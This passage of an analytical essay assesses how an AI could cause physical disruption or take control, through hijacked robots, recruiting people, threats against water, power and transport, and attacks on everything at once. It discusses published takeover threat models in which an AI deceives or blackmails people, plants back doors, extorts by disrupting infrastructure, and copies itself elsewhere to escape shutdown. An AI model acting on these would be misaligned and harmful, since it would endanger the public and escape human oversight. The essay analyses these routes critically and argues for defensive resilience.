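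In the pandemic scenario, the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and few people would be left to charge or repair its machines.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take control first and pursue human extinction later. Once in control, it could make some people build weapons or kill others, and it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would need to be able to maintain itself from the start. But the reply assumes that the AI has already gained control, and it is doubtful that the machines in this inventory could give it that control.

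A blog post by the research group AI Impacts argues, much as Cotra does, that an AI that killed everyone before replacing their labour would be committing suicide. The post adds that the AI could not be confident of making its own chips without practice, which people would notice more easily than lies about its goals. The AI could instead try to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills, but they are spread around the world and would be harder to win over than a small, chosen group.

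AI Impacts acknowledges a gap in this argument, because some people kill others and then themselves. Dependence on human workers would not deter an AI that didn't care about surviving. Such an AI would probably fail to cause extinction, by the RAND study's reasoning, but it could still use all the disruption capacity in the table.

### How much of RAND's robot catastrophe could happen today?

In their paper on robots, Vermeer and colleagues consider attacks that fall short of extinction. Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In this scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. The explosions, fires and chemicals put a million people at risk. The United States loses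 much of its refining capacity, and the attack disrupts a third of its container shipping.

An intruder on a robotaxi company's server could probably block some roads today, and stopping a port may not require any robots. In November 2023 the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet after a cyberattack, and trucks could not collect containers from four major ports for about three days.

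Blowing up the tanks would be much harder, because someone would have to obtain explosives, load them onto the vehicles and arm them. No machine in the inventory can do all of that. The driverless locomotives also mostly don't exist yet, since nearly all American freight trains still have human drivers.

Vermeer and colleagues also sort the possible threats by attacker and severity, in slightly different words from those below.

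| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign by people, AI and robots | Several mass-casualty attacks |
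| Individual | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

All the attackers in this table are people or governments that use AI and robots. The paper says that an AI with the wrong goals could also coordinate a large attack, but the table has no row for an AI acting alone. An AI without human allies would have nobody to load the explosives, so it is unclear how far to the right of the table it could get.

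Some intimidation has already happened on a small scale, as with the hijacked robot vacuums. The catastrophic cases require robots far more capable than today's.

The paper warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an attacker, which is only partly true today. Its figures for robots include drones, driverless vehicles and the simple mobile machines used in warehouses. Millions of these exist, and a malicious update could already make many of them stop, crash or spy. But an update cannot add hands to a robot that lacks them, so millions of machines that could do almost anything for an attacker remain a future possibility. Vermeer and colleagues mostly present it that way, and they want governments to act now because designs and standards are easier to change before the robots are everywhere.

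### Could an AI use people instead of robots?

The lack of capable robots matters less if an AI can find people willing to do physical work for it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that a company builds an AI around 2036 that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to train this one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

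People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs might recruit people through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them well after the takeover. The recruits would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. The AIs could then make money, build factories and weapons, and get other people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. They might also break into so many computer systems that they could disable most other people's equipment.

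Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argue that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. They compare such an AI to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison. Like Cotra, they think a smart enough AI could make good use of today's robots. AI companies might even voluntarily put their AIs in charge of robot fleets. But they doubt a superintelligent AI would need robots at all, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

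Their evidence is that people already respond to AI without being coerced. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o chatbot model, many users demanded its return. Hundreds of people also turned up for a Halloween parade that an AI had made up. These cases are weak evidence that an AI could direct people for months. Humans ran the website that advertised the parade, and the people who came only had to stand in a street. The comparison with a crime boss also overstates the AI's position, because a crime boss usually has an organisation and a reputation before he goes to prison.

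Neither argument conflicts with the grades for today's machines. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need people's help at first, and they expect it to get that help.

Digital AI still depends almost entirely on people to make and repair things, but disruption doesn't always require them, since the French freezers overheated without anyone in the shops touching them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding an organisation to research robot safety, therefore go too far when they write that digital AI affects the physical world "only through human hands".

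The headquarters is the least convincing part of Karnofsky's plan. Hiding some rented servers would be easy, but a weapons factory would face the same obstacles as the secret robot army that Lee considered. Karnofsky replies that the scale of the threat could stay unclear for a long time, and that people might hesitate to attack a well-armed headquarters, as they do with many small countries. Both replies are more plausible if there are hundreds of millions of AIs as capable as skilled professionals. In that case, today's machines would hardly matter, because the AIs could buy or design better ones.

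### Could threats make people cooperate?

An AI that couldn't recruit enough people might threaten them with disruption. It could stop a city's water until someone gave it money or computing power. It could also warn people to leave its servers alone, and they could obey that demand more easily because it wouldn't require them to do anything.

Criminals regularly extort money this way. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline after a ransomware attack and paid the attackers about $4.4 million. But a ransom is paid once, whereas an AI would need people to work for it for years, perhaps the tens of millions that Lee estimates. Workers who obey only out of fear can work slowly, do the job badly or call for help.

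Countries are also harder to coerce than companies. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system repeatedly since 2022 and destroyed far more equipment than any cyberattack has, yet Ukraine has kept fighting.

A threat also has to be believable. An AI could prove that it can stop pumps by stopping some, but this would prompt owners everywhere to look for intruders. Suppose an AI has secret access to 1,000 pumping stations and stops a few of them every month as a warning. After each attack, owners find and close 30% of the access it has left. If the AI gains no new access, it will have about 170 stations after five attacks and fewer than 30 after ten.

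If it breaks into new stations between attacks, its total settles at a level given by a simple formula:

S = a / f

- S is the number of stations it can reach just before each attack.
- a is the number of new stations it gains between attacks.
- f is the share that owners close after each attack.

If the AI broke into 60 new stations a month (*a*) and lost access to 30% of its stations each month (*f*), it would keep access to about *a*/*f* = 200. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the threat lasts only as long as the AI keeps finding new ways in. AI models are getting better at break-ins, which would raise *a*. Defenders can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses, which would raise *f*. A manufacturer can sometimes close access to thousands of machines at once, as DJI did with its vacuums.

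Owners can protect their equipment by disconnecting it, even if they haven't found the intruder. An AI couldn't carry out new threats against a waterworks for as long as the staff could run it disconnected. Robotaxis and other machines that depend on a fleet server would stop working if disconnected, but most cities could manage without robotaxis, as Wuhan did for more than three months. Vermeer and colleagues expect a large attack to destroy public trust in robots, which would take a massive effort to restore. If an AI used hijacked robots once, their owners might therefore switch most of them off the next day.

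Getting rid of the AI itself could be much harder than protecting the pumps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world, including setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet and using specialised AI tools against it. According to 112.ua's *How to Kill a Rogue AI*, the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that shutting it down might be practically impossible. People might therefore secure their most important equipment and still face an AI looking for other targets.

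The power grid is an awkward target for an AI because the AI's own servers run on electricity. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that software is easy to move but a large AI data centre is not. It needs land, cooling, transformers and a grid connection. An AI could still attack a grid that powers few of its servers, so its need for electricity protects a region with many data centres better than one with none. People could also threaten to cut the power to a data centre, since a building that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. A few copies of the AI on ordinary office servers would be much harder to find.

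Threats could probably get an AI money and small favours, but not years of skilled labour from people who wanted it gone. They might also make a government hesitate for a few days or weeks before shutting down a data centre. That delay could be enough if the AI only needed time to copy itself elsewhere.

### What if everything failed at once?

Past attacks ended quickly partly because the rest of the country was working normally. Nobody has attacked water, power, transport and communications across a whole country at the same time, so no past case shows how long recovery would take. A large enough attack might exhaust the supply of repair workers and spare parts.

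An accident in July 2024 comes closest. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash disrupted airports, healthcare and news networks, according to The Sociable. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to restart many of the computers by hand. Most of the affected computers were working again within about a week.

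This is fairly reassuring about a single fault with a single fix. But the electricity and phones kept working, nothing was physically broken, and nobody tried to stop the repairs. An attacker could cause different faults at different sites and hide some of them in the backups.

A rough formula shows how repairs could pile up:

T = N × d / c

- T is the number of days until the last site is working again.
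- N is the number of damaged sites.
- d is the number of days a specialist needs at each one.
- c is the number of specialists.

Suppose there are 50 specialists and one specialist needs three days to restore a site. If attackers hit 100 sites, roughly the number that intruders targeted in the July water campaign, the last will be working again after six days. If they hit 2,000, it will take 120 days. A town with two operators could probably run its pumps by hand for six days but not for 120. In practice, utilities would repair the most important sites first, and local staff could do some of the work with advice by phone. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many specialists a country could call on, so we don't know how many simultaneous failures would overwhelm them.

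Spare parts would matter more if the attack broke equipment. A supplier can ship a new PLC while stock lasts, but a large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive. Remote commands alone can damage heavy equipment, as Idaho National Laboratory showed when it wrecked a diesel generator in a 2007 test. Doing this at hundreds of sites would be much harder, because each has its own protective relays and most attackers have struggled to break even one machine.

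After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, repair crews and parts were short, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. An AI couldn't knock down thousands of power lines, so its damage should be quicker to repair. But repair crews also need fuel, phones and clear roads, and an attacker could disrupt all of these at once.

An AI that made repeated threats would gradually lose access to the machines it controlled. It could avoid this by attacking everything at once, but it would then have little left to threaten anyone with, and the workers who kept its data centres running might lose water and power themselves. Such an attack would make most sense for an AI that did not care about its own survival, or one that needed to distract people while it did something else.

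*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about an attack of this kind. RAND ran it four times, and each time 10 to 16 people spent two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were spreading through the world's networks. The agents had taken over water and power controls as well as robots and drones.

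Many players thought that the country's current capabilities would not be enough and it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so widely. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a plan for finding and shutting down hijacked machines. The exercise suggests that people with relevant experience don't know of an adequate plan for dealing with such an attack. It is not evidence that an AI could carry out the attack, because the designers wrote the AI's success into the story.

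The players also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Blaming the wrong one could therefore do more harm than the machines. If an AI disrupted one country and its leaders blamed another, people might start a war that the AI could not have fought. Working out who is responsible can be slow, as it was after the July water attacks.

Some researchers think better preparation could contain even very capable attackers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a future superintelligence, though nobody can test that yet. Jackson (2026) makes a more modest case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem and that countries should count the costs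 of these incidents against the benefits of AI.

Trained operators, spare controllers and clean backups would help against any attacker, human or AI. A government could test them before an attack, for example by asking every water utility in a region to run its plant by hand during the same week.
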